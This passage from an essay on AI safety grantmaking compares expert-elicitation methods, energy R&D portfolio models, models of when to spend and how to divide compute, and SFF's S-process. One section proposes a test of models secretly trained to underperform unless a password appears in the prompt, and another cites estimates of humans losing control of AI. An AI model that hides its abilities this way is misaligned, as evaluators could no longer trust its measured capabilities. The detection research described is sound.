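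The larger study required far more work. Each expert estimated ten parts of the attack at five levels of AI ability, giving four numbers per estimate in each of two rounds, for a total of 400 numbers plus written reasons. Murray and colleagues estimate that one such model takes up to a month of part-time work from each expert. They provided practice questions and advice on forecasting, and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) questioned the experts about their reasons.

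This effort did not prevent every mistake. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline figure, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider intervals when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect from people who take their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation suggests that the width of an interval means different things to different experts, and the means computed from those intervals have the same problem. It doesn't prove that an expert was wrong, since a lone dissenter may know something that the others don't.

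A small test gives more reason for confidence. Before an expert reviewed the baseline figures for a cyber risk model, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the model's twelve probabilities, along with the written reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one person, but it shows that a specialist can do more than approve the numbers provided.

### What the effort costs

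A demanding task does not always deter experts. About a fifth of the people SaferAI approached for the larger study took part, compared with about a tenth for the ten-minute IAPS survey. The comparison is loose, because SaferAI approached a small number of people with established track records or experience of similar studies.

Finding enough expert time to cover many areas is harder. Estimates at three budgets for all 105 areas on the IAPS list would take each expert about 79 hours at the pilot's rate of 15 minutes per question, which the pilot team considered short. Five areas would take under four hours. It therefore makes sense to use ratings to draw up a shortlist, then a structured protocol to assess the areas on it.

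SaferAI also tried replacing the experts with a language model. It had human estimates for only one of its nine attack scenarios, so for the others it asked the model to answer as five different specialists. On the scenario that both the humans and the model covered, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and they sometimes implied less than a tenth of the increase in total risk that the human estimates did. Returns to research are also quantities, often with long tails, so simulated experts would probably be least reliable for the estimates a funder most needs. Newer models may do better, but we cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the human or model estimates were closer to the truth.

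### Energy research and the level of public spending

In a series of surveys, energy analysts asked specialists what technologies such as solar panels and nuclear reactors would cost in future if governments spent various amounts on research and development (R&D). The AI studies did not ask how results would vary with spending. In a typical energy survey, specialists might estimate the cost of solar electricity in 2030 if public spending stays as it is, and then again for a larger budget. The differences between the estimates give a return curve.

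*Future Costs of Key Low-Carbon Energy Technologies* (Baker, Bosetti and colleagues, 2015) puts thirteen of these surveys on a common basis. The surveys covered five technologies, and research teams had run them over five years using different methods. The experts expected costs to fall by 2030 as R&D spending rose. But agreement was limited, both among experts and across surveys, on which technologies would benefit most from the spending.

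This result is awkward for a funder, who already believes research helps and mainly wants to know where it helps most. The agreement that more money lowers costs may also be partly due to the format. In SaferAI's pilot, some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks were ordered by difficulty. An expert who sees three budgets in ascending order may feel a similar pressure to make each answer better than the last. One remedy is to give half the panel the budgets in reverse order and compare the results.

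Baker and colleagues found that an additional study changed the spread of cost estimates more for some technologies than for others. They suggest using a large and varied group of experts and more than one way of collecting their answers.

The elicitation format affects what an analyst can notice. In an interview, the analyst can see that an expert has misunderstood the question, or ask what would have to happen for the cost to fall below the stated minimum. An online form reaches more people for less money, but it usually records only the final numbers. *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations for Policy* (Diaz Anadon, Bosetti and colleagues, 2014) examined a format that combined online tools with group meetings. Discussion does not guarantee understanding, however. SaferAI's pilot included live discussion, but its organisers learned only afterwards that two experts had misinterpreted the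 question.

Drawing on ten energy protocols, Diaz Anadon and colleagues stress how hard it is to match the questions to the model that will use the answers. If a portfolio model requires the cost in 2030 at three budgets, a survey about 2050 at one budget is of little use, however carefully the experts answered. So the analyst should choose the model before writing the questions.

### The plan to elicit inputs for a model of AI risk

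The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project began by building a model of the main disputed claims about catastrophic risk from AI and the links between them. Software could use the model to calculate how likely various failures would be, but it needed probabilities from experts as inputs.

The team decided that the field was not yet understood well enough to ask experts to check the network's structure, collect their distributions for each claim, and run a simulation. Experts disagreed about the assumptions behind the claims and used the same words in different ways. If two people define human-level AI differently, for example, it makes no sense to average their dates for its arrival.

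So the team planned to start with concepts. In pile sorting, an exercise borrowed from anthropology, each expert would sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain the choices aloud. An interviewer would ask how the groups were related and whether colleagues would agree. Comparing the piles would show where experts pictured the field differently. Numerical questions, including how confident the experts were, would come later.

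When the team described the plan, they had tried the exercise only among themselves and had not worked out how to summarise the results except by describing the conversations at length. They appear never to have published answers from outside experts, and the later numerical stage does not seem to have taken place.

Questions about research returns can also be ambiguous. "Solving interpretability" could mean explaining one behaviour of a small model or predicting everything a large one will do, and a probability is of little use until the expert and the funder agree on what the phrase means. If the funder chooses an outcome that people with different theories would recognise if they saw it, they can ask for numbers without first settling every dispute about concepts.

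### Questions for one programme at three budgets

For a programme to find hidden abilities in AI models, one of the better-supported areas in the IAPS survey, the outcome could be the result of a public test in December 2029. An independent institute prepares 200 models and secretly trains 100 of them to fail at some skill unless the prompt contains a password. Research teams then try to identify the altered models. A team's result counts only if the team has published its method and wrongly flags no more than five of the 100 unaltered models. The milestone is to find at least 90 of the altered models, and anyone can check whether a team has reached it.

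Under the instructions, experts assume that the test takes place and that the funder spends the stated amount between 2027 and 2029. For other funders and AI companies, they assume the spending they would expect in that case. The answer at $0 is therefore an estimate of what would happen without the grant, and the difference between that answer and the answer at a larger budget reflects the grant's counterfactual value.

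The panel would then answer these questions:

1. If the funder spends $0, how many altered models will the best method find? Give the lowest and highest plausible numbers, a best guess that is as likely to be too high as too low, and your confidence in the range.
2. Answer the same question for $10 million.
3. Answer it again for $50 million.
4. How many more altered models would the best method find with $10 million than with $0, and with $50 million than with $10 million? Give the same four numbers for each difference.
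5. At each budget, what is the chance of finding at least 90?
6. If a method reaches 90, what is the chance that at least two of the three largest AI companies report using it before a major release within a year?

The sixth question connects the technical result to some benefit outside the laboratory. Splitting the path from research to safety further would make each step easier to estimate, but Murray and colleagues warn that experts may then imagine a different mechanism at each step, so that their combined answers describe no single plausible course of events.

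Suppose one expert answers the first three questions as follows, and the analyst stretches the ranges to 90% in proportion.

| Budget | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30 | 65 | 50 | 80% | 28 to 67 |
| $10 million | 45 | 80 | 65 | 75% | 41 to 83 |
| $50 million | 55 | 95 | 80 | 75% | 50 to 98 |

The first $10 million raises the expert's best guess by 15 models, and the next $40 million raises it by 15 more, so the later money adds only a quarter as many models per dollar. But it adds several times as much per dollar to the chance of reaching the milestone of 90 models. The expert's answers imply that this chance is almost zero with no funding, about 1% with $10 million, and between 18% and 30% with $50 million, depending on the curve the analyst fits. These answers support a small grant if partial detection is useful, and a large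 one if companies would only adopt a method that finds nearly everything.

The fourth question, about differences, is needed because the first three answers don't show how the results at different budgets are related. The intervals for $0 and $10 million overlap a great deal, mostly because the expert doesn't know how hard the problem is, and it would be equally hard at either budget. A model that treated the two answers as independent would give about a one in five chance that the extra $10 million makes the result worse. The expert may think this almost impossible, and can say so when answering the fourth question.

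The test in December 2029 would check only the answer for the budget the funder chose. If the funder spent $50 million and the best method found 45 models, the result would fall outside this expert's 90% interval. Nobody would find out how many models the best method would have found if the funder had spent nothing.

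## The case for computing the budget from elicited distributions

If a panel answered questions like these for several programmes, someone would still have to turn the answers into a budget. The specialists are badly placed to do this because each knows one programme well and will probably think it deserves more money. Decision analysts prefer to ask specialists only what research in their own field might achieve, then calculate the budget from their answers. Anyone can then change an assumption and see how the budget changes.

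### From return curves to a division of the money

The analyst draws one possible return curve for each programme from the experts' distributions, and repeats this several thousand times. For any division of the budget, the average benefit over these draws is the expected benefit. The analyst then moves money from the programme where the last dollar adds least to the one where another dollar would add most. When the marginal returns are equal, no small move can raise the total expected benefit.

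Take programmes A and B from the earlier example and a budget of $30 million. Suppose that spending x million dollars on either programme yields a benefit of

k × ln(1 + x/10)

With this curve, the first $10 million yields 0.69k, the second 0.41k and the third 0.29k. The expert is uncertain only about k and gives a 90% interval of 1 to 9 for A and 0.3 to 30 for B. As before, both medians are 3, but the mean is 3.75 for A and 8.0 for B.

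The slope of the curve is k/(10 + x). A funder who uses the medians finds the same slope for both programmes whenever they receive equal amounts, and so gives each $15 million. But the expected benefit depends on the means. At $15 million each, the next million would add 0.15 units in A and 0.32 in B, so money should move to B until

3.75/(10 + a) = 8.0/(10 + b), with a + b = 30

The solution is about $6 million for A and $24 million for B. (The Survival and Flourishing Fund skips the curve-fitting by having its evaluators state such slopes themselves.)

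The new, unequal split raises the expected benefit from 10.8 units to 11.6, or by about 7%. But if the values of the two programmes are independent, the equal split would turn out better about 60% of the time. The unequal split does better on average only because it produces much more benefit when B is extremely valuable.

Those cases lie in the upper tail of B's distribution, where the expert's judgement is weakest. A wider or narrower interval around the same median changes the division a great deal:

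| 90% interval for B | Mean for B | Money for A | Money for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 15 | 4.8 | $12 million | $18 million |
| 0.3 to 30 | 8.0 | $6 million | $24 million |
| 0.15 to 60 | 15.8 | $0 | $30 million |

Supporters of the calculation can fairly reply that the expected benefit varies much less than the division does. If the middle row is right and the funder uses either of the other two, the expected benefit falls by only 3 or 4%, because near the best division the last dollar produces about the same benefit in both programmes.

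That reply depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose B yields nothing until it has received $25 million, as may be true of the security areas that seem to need large programmes. A grant of $24 million would then be wasted, so the analyst has to compare lump sums for B. Even with a smooth curve, the best split depends on how quickly returns diminish. If they diminish more slowly, with 50 instead of 10 in the formula for both programmes, the whole $30 million should go to B. If experts give estimates at only two or three budgets, the analyst has little data for estimating that number.

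### Spillovers, and money held back for later

In the example, money spent on A does nothing for B. Suppose instead that A produces tools that B's researchers also use, so that each dollar spent on A helps B as much as 50 cents spent directly on B. The best division is then about $19 million for A and $11 million for B, which reverses the earlier division even though nobody's estimate of either programme's value has changed.

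The returns to different programmes may be correlated: two interpretability programmes, for instance, might both fail because future models turn out to be too complicated to understand. If their benefits add up, this shared risk doesn't change the expected total, though a funder who wants to avoid complete failure should care about it. Correlation also matters if the programmes are substitutes. Once one method for detecting deception works well, a second is worth much less, so the calculation should not count both at full value.

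The funder can also hold back some money until it knows more. Suppose a quick pilot study could show whether B's k is above or below its median of 3. If it is above, its mean is 14.7 and almost all the money should go to B. If it is below, its mean is 1.3 and about $27 million should go to A. The expected benefit, averaged over the two results, is 12.8 units, compared with 11.6 without the study. The funder could therefore spend up to about $5 million of the $30 million on the pilot and expect to do no worse.

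Decision analysts call this gain the value of information. It comes entirely from the chance to choose differently, so a study that could not change the budget has no value in this sense. Even a free pilot would not be worthwhile here if waiting for its results reduced the value of the research by more than about 10%.

### An optimal budget for American energy research

Energy analysts have carried out the whole process, from interviews to a recommended budget. *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (Chan and Diaz Anadon, 2016) used 2009–2011 surveys of about 100 experts on 25 technologies in six areas. Each expert recommended a yearly research budget for their own area. They then estimated the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each technology's cost in 2030 if spending stayed at its present level, and if it were half, equal to or ten times the budget they recommended.

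The analysts needed a common unit to compare cheaper batteries with cheaper reactors. They entered the costs into MARKAL, a model that finds the cheapest way for the American economy to meet its demand for energy, and measured the benefit as economic surplus, the total gain to consumers and producers in dollars. MARKAL also accounts for interactions between technologies, such as cheaper storage making solar power more useful or better petrol engines reducing demand for electric cars. Chan and Diaz Anadon used 1,200 runs to estimate the expected surplus for 262,144 combinations of budgets, fitted a smooth surface to the results, and searched it for the best way to divide each total budget.

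The table shows the best way to divide each of three yearly totals. The return is the extra economic surplus per year in 2030 from an extra dollar of yearly research spending.

| Area | Total $2.5bn | Return | Total $5bn | Return | Total $15bn | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy storage | $0.08bn | $190 | $0.66bn | $26 | $0.53bn | $2.0 |
| Solar panels | $0.10bn | $95 | $0.98bn | $26 | $1.02bn | $2.1 |
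| Bioenergy | $0.15bn | $73 | $1.19bn | $26 | $1.56bn | $2.1 |
| Vehicles | $0.33bn | $31 | $0.33bn | $20 | $2.89bn | $2.1 |
| Nuclear | $0.60bn | $15 | $0.60bn | $9.1 | $3.73bn | $2.1 |
| Fossil energy | $1.25bn | $8.1 | $1.25bn | $5.1 | $5.27bn | $2.1 |

At $15 billion the returns are practically equal, as they should be. But at $2.5 billion, half the money goes to fossil energy, although another dollar for storage would return more than twenty times as much. This happens because the experts had not considered smaller budgets for fossil energy, and the analysts chose not to extrapolate beyond the range of the questions. Spending on the six areas was $2.1 billion in 2009, so the recommendation is least informative near the actual budget. A safety funder can avoid this problem by including $0 among the budgets in the questionnaire.

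The best evidence for computing the budget from experts' estimates is that the result can differ greatly from the sum of what the same experts recommend directly. For each area, Chan and Diaz Anadon based their analysis on one "representative expert", whose cost estimates were close to the average. The budgets that these six people recommended add up to $5.3 billion, with 54% for fossil energy, 4% for solar panels and 2% for storage. The optimal $5 billion budget, computed from their cost estimates, gives these areas 25%, 20% and 13%. Nobody had asked the experts to consider trade-offs with other areas, so they had not contradicted themselves.

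The weakest inputs are probably the ones that affect the result most. Relying on six of the hundred experts discards most of the disagreement among them. The analysts could instead have averaged the experts or looked for a budget that does reasonably well on everyone's estimates. The percentiles don't cover the most extreme 10% at each end, and Chan and Diaz Anadon acknowledge that any choice of curve to fill in the rest is arbitrary. Most of the spillovers did not come from the experts either. In the vehicle survey, experts re-estimated one technology's cost on the assumption that another's was already known, but this was so tiring that the research group supplied the correlations for all 25 technologies.

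Chan and Diaz Anadon write that the US Department of Energy and several other government organisations had shown interest in this kind of method, but they do not report that anyone used it to set a budget.

### The Department of Energy's own model

The department had already commissioned a similar tool, the Stochastic Energy Deployment System (SEDS), which six national laboratories and a consulting firm developed between 2007 and 2011. *Energy sector portfolio analysis with uncertainty* (Milford, Henrion and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Interviewers questioned 167 experts, between three and nine for each technology, about three levels of public funding: none, the planned amount, and double that. For each level, the experts estimated the chance that research would produce an appreciable advance, then gave a distribution for the size of the advance if it did.

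This division into two questions would suit AI safety because many programmes may achieve nothing, and a lognormal curve cannot represent that result. If the first question is about the chance of any advance, an expert who thinks a programme has a 60% chance of complete failure can say so directly.

The SEDS team averaged the experts' probabilities and fed them into a simulation of the energy market, where buyers choose between technologies by cost and other features. The simulation estimated the effects on consumer spending, greenhouse gas emissions and energy imports. It could also plot each portfolio's average benefit against its risk, leaving officials to decide how much risk to accept. A run with 100 random draws took a few minutes on a desktop computer, which made it practical to try dozens of portfolios. Early versions of the simulation treated all the uncertainties as independent.

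Milford and colleagues publish no recommended budget, and describe their numerical findings as preliminary and now outdated. The department's analysts generally received SEDS well during its development, but there is no report of a funding decision based on it. Presenting the results was harder than the team had expected. They began with short lessons on reading statistical charts, but found that the lessons took time from the results and still left many people confused. A philanthropic funder with a small staff might manage better, but a board that doesn't understand a distribution is unlikely to halve a programme it favours because of it.

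Elicited distributions can be badly wrong in the tails, as solar power shows. By about 2019 it was competitive with fossil fuels for many uses. According to Milford and colleagues, the combined distributions from three other sets of interviews, including those by the Harvard group, had given this less than a 1% chance of happening by 2030. Research was only partly responsible for the fall in cost, since subsidies and mass purchasing also contributed, and some of the experts had worked from technical assumptions that may have made their cost estimates too high. Chan and Diaz Anadon's results, which draw on the Harvard interviews, still placed solar panels among the areas with the highest returns, though the experts' pessimism may have caused those returns to be understated.

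### When to spend on AI safety

AI safety has no counterpart to MARKAL. Nobody has a tested way to convert the number of altered AI models that a detection method finds into a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Models of safety spending therefore leave out the separate programmes and represent the return to all safety work with one or a few numbers.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked how quickly philanthropists should spend their money. In their model, a single funder controls all the philanthropic money for AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and on gaining influence over AI developers, and how much to keep invested. The aim is to have enough research and influence by the time AGI arrives, on an unknown date.

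In Cook's model, a year's research progress is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power of 0.3, so doubling the spending yields about 23% more progress (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). The exponent is Cook's own guess, and Cook admits to spending as little as five minutes on some of the model's inputs. Cook's 90% interval for the exponent is 0.1 to 0.6. At the ends of that interval, doubling the spending would yield 7% or 52% more progress.

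The exponent also determines how much research is lost by spending a budget faster. If research does not go out of date, $10 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as $100 million in one year when the exponent is 0.3, and two and a half times as much when it is 0.6. This helps explain why Cook and Corlouer find that funders should spend faster when returns diminish more slowly.

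They concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, when funders were spending at most 3%. The expected date of AGI accounts for much of this range. When they assumed that safety was a hard problem, the best rate was about 35% with a median AGI date of 2030 and about 8% with a median of 2040. In a later version, they replaced nearly all the single guesses with distributions, and the best fixed rate was 4 to 6%.

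Most of the optimal schedules were only 5 to 15% better than simply spending whatever the investments earn. As with A and B, the best plan changes a great deal with the inputs, but a reasonable, imperfect plan does only modestly worse. The model was least realistic about the money. More than half of the wealth behind Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the available funds belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. Their later version allowed that capital might shrink.

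### How much a society should spend

In 2025, the economist Charles Jones considered the broader question of how much to spend on reducing AI risk. He ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, should pay for safety research, as Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In a 2016 model, Jones divided research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. If extra consumption loses its value quickly as people grow richer, a society should shift its research towards safety over time.

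How much a country should spend on AI safety research depends heavily on how much the research would reduce the risk, as some invented figures show. Suppose a country of 300 million people values preventing one death at $10 million. Lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point is then worth 300 million × 0.01 × $10 million, or $30 trillion. If $100 billion of research lowers that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point, the research is worth $300 billion and the country should pay for it. If the reduction is only a thousandth of a point, the research is worth $30 billion and the country should not. Safety researchers could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the size of the reduction. The value of human survival may justify enormous spending, but the country can't tell whether it does without estimating that reduction.

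### Dividing an AI company's compute

Gan's own model concerns compute, the processing power that AI companies divide between research and customers. It compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from research that makes models more capable. In the main scenario, AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the top human experts in 18 months. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The chance that humans lose control of AI in this scenario is 75%.

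For the return to safety work, Gan relies on a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a stricter safety regime lowers that chance from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start and works out how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. The result follows from the example's judgements, as Gan acknowledges, and is not a measurement.

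Two further assumptions determine the shape of the return curve. Half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. Doubling this share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Suppose customers may lose 11.5% of the value they would otherwise receive from services during the 18 months. That loss allows a constant safety share of nearly 15%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects for longer.

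Whether to take safety compute from customers or from capability research depends on whether customers could use the compute that becomes free when capability research ends. If they could use it at once, slowing the research would keep a lot of compute from them for longer, so it is better to take the safety compute from customers now. If they could not, it is better to slow capability research. In the main scenario, the answer changes when customers can use 63.5% of all compute at that point.

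This threshold hardly changes (to 65%) if safety research is twice as productive as Gan assumes, and it falls to 54% if safety research is a quarter as productive. The shape of the returns curve matters more. If nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, the threshold exceeds 100%, so the compute should come from capability research regardless of how much compute customers could use. An elicitation for this model should therefore cover how quickly the returns to safety compute diminish, as well as how large they are.

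Gan also calculates the value of information for a company that must commit to a division of its compute before it knows how safety research works. The calculation covers thirteen possibilities, including some in which safety research is unproductive and others in which it also speeds up capability research. If customers can use all the freed compute, the best fixed plan adds at most 5.9 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, compared with a plan made in full knowledge. Learning whether safety research speeds up capabilities would eliminate this worst-case loss, but learning whether it is unproductive would not reduce it at all.

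If safety research also advances capabilities, this spillover reduces delay and customers' losses, so the company can spend more on safety research. The result assumes constant plans and free, perfect information, but it still gives a reason to ask experts about spillovers as carefully as about direct benefits.

### What automated safety research does to the return curve

Much safety research now needs people who are hard to find, so the return curve flattens early. If AI systems could do the research, a funder could buy more of it by paying for more compute, and the curve would flatten later. In the example of A and B, this is like raising the 10 in the formula, which favours concentrating the money in the programme with the higher mean. The curve would still flatten early if people had to check every result, since their time would be the scarce resource.

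Automation also changes the value of waiting. Suppose that money spent in two years will buy three times as much research as money spent now, but the results may come too late to matter. A funder has $30 million for one programme with the same logarithmic curve. If there is a 50% chance that the later results come too late, the best plan is to spend $20 million now and save the rest, but if the chance is 20%, it is to spend only $2 million now. Experts who estimate returns to research therefore also need a view on how soon AI systems will be able to do this work, and how much time will then be left for the results to matter.

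Neither model of safety spending fully accounts for automated research. Cook and Corlouer mention AI assistants as a limitation but doubt that they matter much. For a final period when everyone knows that AGI is close, they assume an exponent of only 0.05, so doubling research spending would yield less than 4% more. They reason that only a few people inside the leading company would have the information and tools to do useful work. If outside funders could buy the work of automated researchers at that stage, the exponent might be much higher, and it would make sense to save more money for that period.

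In Gan's main scenario, better models make capability research ten times as fast by the end but do not make safety research more productive. This is a strong assumption, and it supports the advice to use safety compute early. Gan calculates that raising safety's share relative to customers' over time could make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months. A tenfold gain like the one assumed for capability research would easily meet this condition, though meeting it would not be enough to justify raising the share.

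AI companies will probably have the best automated researchers first and may use them for safety without a grant. This would increase the amount of safety research but reduce the counterfactual value of additional outside funding. A funder could ask each expert for two return curves, one assuming that AI systems do most of the experiments by 2028 and one assuming that they do not, and for the probability of each case.

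## The case for delegating to evaluators who state marginal values

No funder appears to have set an AI safety budget from full probability distributions, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has used a simpler kind of elicited number to decide many grants. Since 2019 it has asked small groups of evaluators how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and has used software to turn their answers into recommended amounts. The totals in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, together with the 2025 round, come to about $146 million over twelve rounds.

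SFF calls the method the S-process, where S stands for simulation. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, Jaan Tallinn, the fund's longtime funder, developed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka.

### From stated values to grants

The most detailed account of a round is *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He was one of six evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, in the second half of 2021. Tallinn chose them for variety of outlook, with some randomness, and mixed newcomers with people who had served before.

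Each recommender draws a marginal value function for every applicant, a curve that gives the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. In 2021 the software had three controls: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature in between. The list of applicants also included an imaginary one called "hold", which stood for saving the money for a later round. Recommenders therefore had to compare each applicant with waiting as well as with the other applicants.

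Over several long meetings, the recommenders question one another and revise their curves, while software shows them where they disagree. This process resembles the IDEA protocol and has the same risk that discussion makes people's errors more alike. The discussion does change minds, as it did with Mowshowitz, who began by thinking that Ought, which was building research tools on the language model GPT-3, would do more harm than good. By the end he thought it was probably worth funding, though not by him, and he stopped trying to dissuade the others.

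The curves lock at the end of the last meeting. The software then has the recommenders take turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant's next dollar they value most, given what that applicant has already received. Tallinn, the funder, controls how much each recommender can spend by drawing similar curves that show how much he values the next dollar each of them allocates. In the 2021 round, the recommender with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least.

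### Two recommenders and three applicants

Suppose Ada and Ben each have $250,000 to divide among a theory group, a training programme and an evaluations lab. Ada values the first dollar to the theory group at 10 points and thinks the training programme is worthless. Ben thinks the reverse. Both value the lab's first dollar at 8. Each value falls by 2 points for every $100,000 that applicant receives, whoever gives it.

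Ada gives her first $100,000 to the theory group. The group's next dollar is then worth 8 to her, the same as the lab's first, so she divides the rest between the two. Ben does the same with the training programme and the lab. When the money runs out, the theory group's next dollar is worth 6 to Ada, the training programme's is worth 6 to Ben, and the lab's is worth 6 to both.

Now suppose a single $500,000 budget follows the average of their two functions instead. The lab's first dollar is still worth 8, but the theory group and the training programme start at only 5, because each gets zero from one of the two recommenders.

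| Applicant | Ada's value for the first dollar | Ben's value for the first dollar | Money if they take turns | Money if their functions are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10 | 0 | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Training programme | 0 | 10 | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Evaluations lab | 8 | 8 | $100,000 | $220,000 |

Taking turns favours projects that one person loves over projects that everyone likes, and averaging does the reverse. Even though Ada and Ben have strong preferences, each gets about 8% more value, by their own function, from the averaged division than from taking turns. When they take turns and Ada gives a dollar to the lab, Ben benefits too, but the algorithm counts only the value to Ada. The same is true of Ben's dollars, so the lab gets less than either of them would like. Economists call this underfunding of a public good.

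But averaging only makes sense if Ada's and Ben's points mean the same thing. If Ada multiplied all her numbers by ten, a plain average would reflect her views almost entirely. Taking turns would still give the same result, because the algorithm never compares one person's numbers with another's. This is an advantage in a field with no agreed unit of benefit.

### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, divided into three tracks. Six were in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track, which focused on liberty and the concentration of power, and three in the Fairness Track, which focused on who benefits from AI. Recommenders in every track could fund applicants of any kind. Three of the nine who made their names public also appear in *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), so the panel is not entirely new each time.

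Recommenders chose from only some of the applications. A separate group, called speculators, can make quick grants before a round, and only applications that have won one are guaranteed a place in the round. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had won such a grant.

Of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended, $3.58 million came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant that follows the average of everyone's functions, weighted so that each person has equal influence. This reduces the public goods problem only a little, because the simulated participant accounts for about a tenth of the money.

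The table shows three applicants that work on AI: the research organisation FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and MIRI, the nonprofit where Bensinger ran the 2021 survey.

| Applicant | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
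| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |

FAR AI looks like the evaluations lab in the example because nearly three-quarters of its money came from the average. MIRI had at least one champion in the Freedom Track and got nothing from the average. After MIRI had received more than $1.5 million from a few people, the average value of its next dollar may have been lower than that of other applicants, so the zero doesn't mean that recommenders on average thought MIRI worthless.

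The form of the grants may also have played a part. Most of the grant money for FAR AI and GovAI was pledged at 25 cents for each dollar they raised from other donors, and the algorithm values such pledges more highly because they require outside money. FAR AI had to raise about $2.9 million elsewhere to claim its full $719,000. If those donors would have given anyway, the algorithm credits SFF with money it did not attract.

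Tallinn's choice of whom to trust mattered a great deal. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct $2–4 million each. The Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million per person, while the Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million, or $0.6 million per person.

The whole round also cost far more than the $10–20 million SFF had estimated. The total exceeded the top of SFF's estimate in nine of the twelve rounds since 2019, although by less than 3% in three of those, and no round fell below its estimate. SFF may just estimate cautiously, but the pattern also fits a funder who looks at what more money would buy and decides to spend more.

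The 2026 main round had the same three tracks, and SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September. SFF expected to distribute $20–40 million across the main round and separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Manifund puts the year's figure at $64 million, based mostly on published recommendations, so SFF seems to have exceeded its estimate again.

### Why let one enthusiast decide?

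SFF designed the system to fund projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not. The argument for this is strongest where a few projects produce most of the benefit and only specialists can recognise them. If one recommender understands an unusual theoretical approach and five do not, averaging their opinions will probably leave it unfunded. When recommenders take turns allocating money, the specialist can fund it without persuading anyone. Funders outside the S-process also face the question of whether to spread money over rival opinions like this or average them first.

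The method also requires less trust from the funder than hiring a grantmaker does. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Austin Chen, Habryka stresses that the funder decides last. Before promising anything, a donor can see exactly which grants another million dollars would fund and who favoured them. If the reasoning looks poor, a donor who had meant to give $2 million can give $200,000 or nothing.

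With a recorded function, a funder can also estimate how a budget that nobody has spent would be divided. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF simulated what the same recommenders would have done with another $5 million and another $15 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 of the first $5 million and $990,000 of the next $10 million. A list of promise scores, like the one from the IAPS survey, can't show that the better place for money depends on how much there is. The figures for the next $10 million are less reliable, because Tallinn's curves for the recommenders ended at $5 million and SFF had to extrapolate.

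Finally, the rules are explicit, so people can work out what the rules reward. Mowshowitz published a list of ten things that helped applicants get money, including some he disliked, such as knowing the right people. He argues that keeping such rules secret would mainly protect insiders, who learn them anyway.

### What participants found wrong with it

The most serious complaint is that in 2021 a recommender could value an applicant at zero but not below, so the algorithm treated useless and dangerous applicants alike. If Ben thought that each dollar to the theory group did 10 points of damage, averaging would give the group nothing, but Ada would still give it $200,000. Mowshowitz faced a case like this when he strongly objected to a grant for AI Objectives, a project hosted by the Foresight Institute, because he thought its agenda was harmful. The project got the money anyway. Economists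 and philosophers call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can act alone, the more likely one of them is to make a mistake that the others would have avoided.

The recommenders had some defences. Several applicants lost support after other recommenders argued that they were harmful, and the group never used its last resort, an ultimatum. Mowshowitz suggested letting people enter negative numbers that everyone could see. By 2025 SFF was marking grants that a recommender wished to publicly reject, which warns other donors but doesn't block the grant. Ovelle Bio, a company, was recommended for $667,000 despite at least two such objections.

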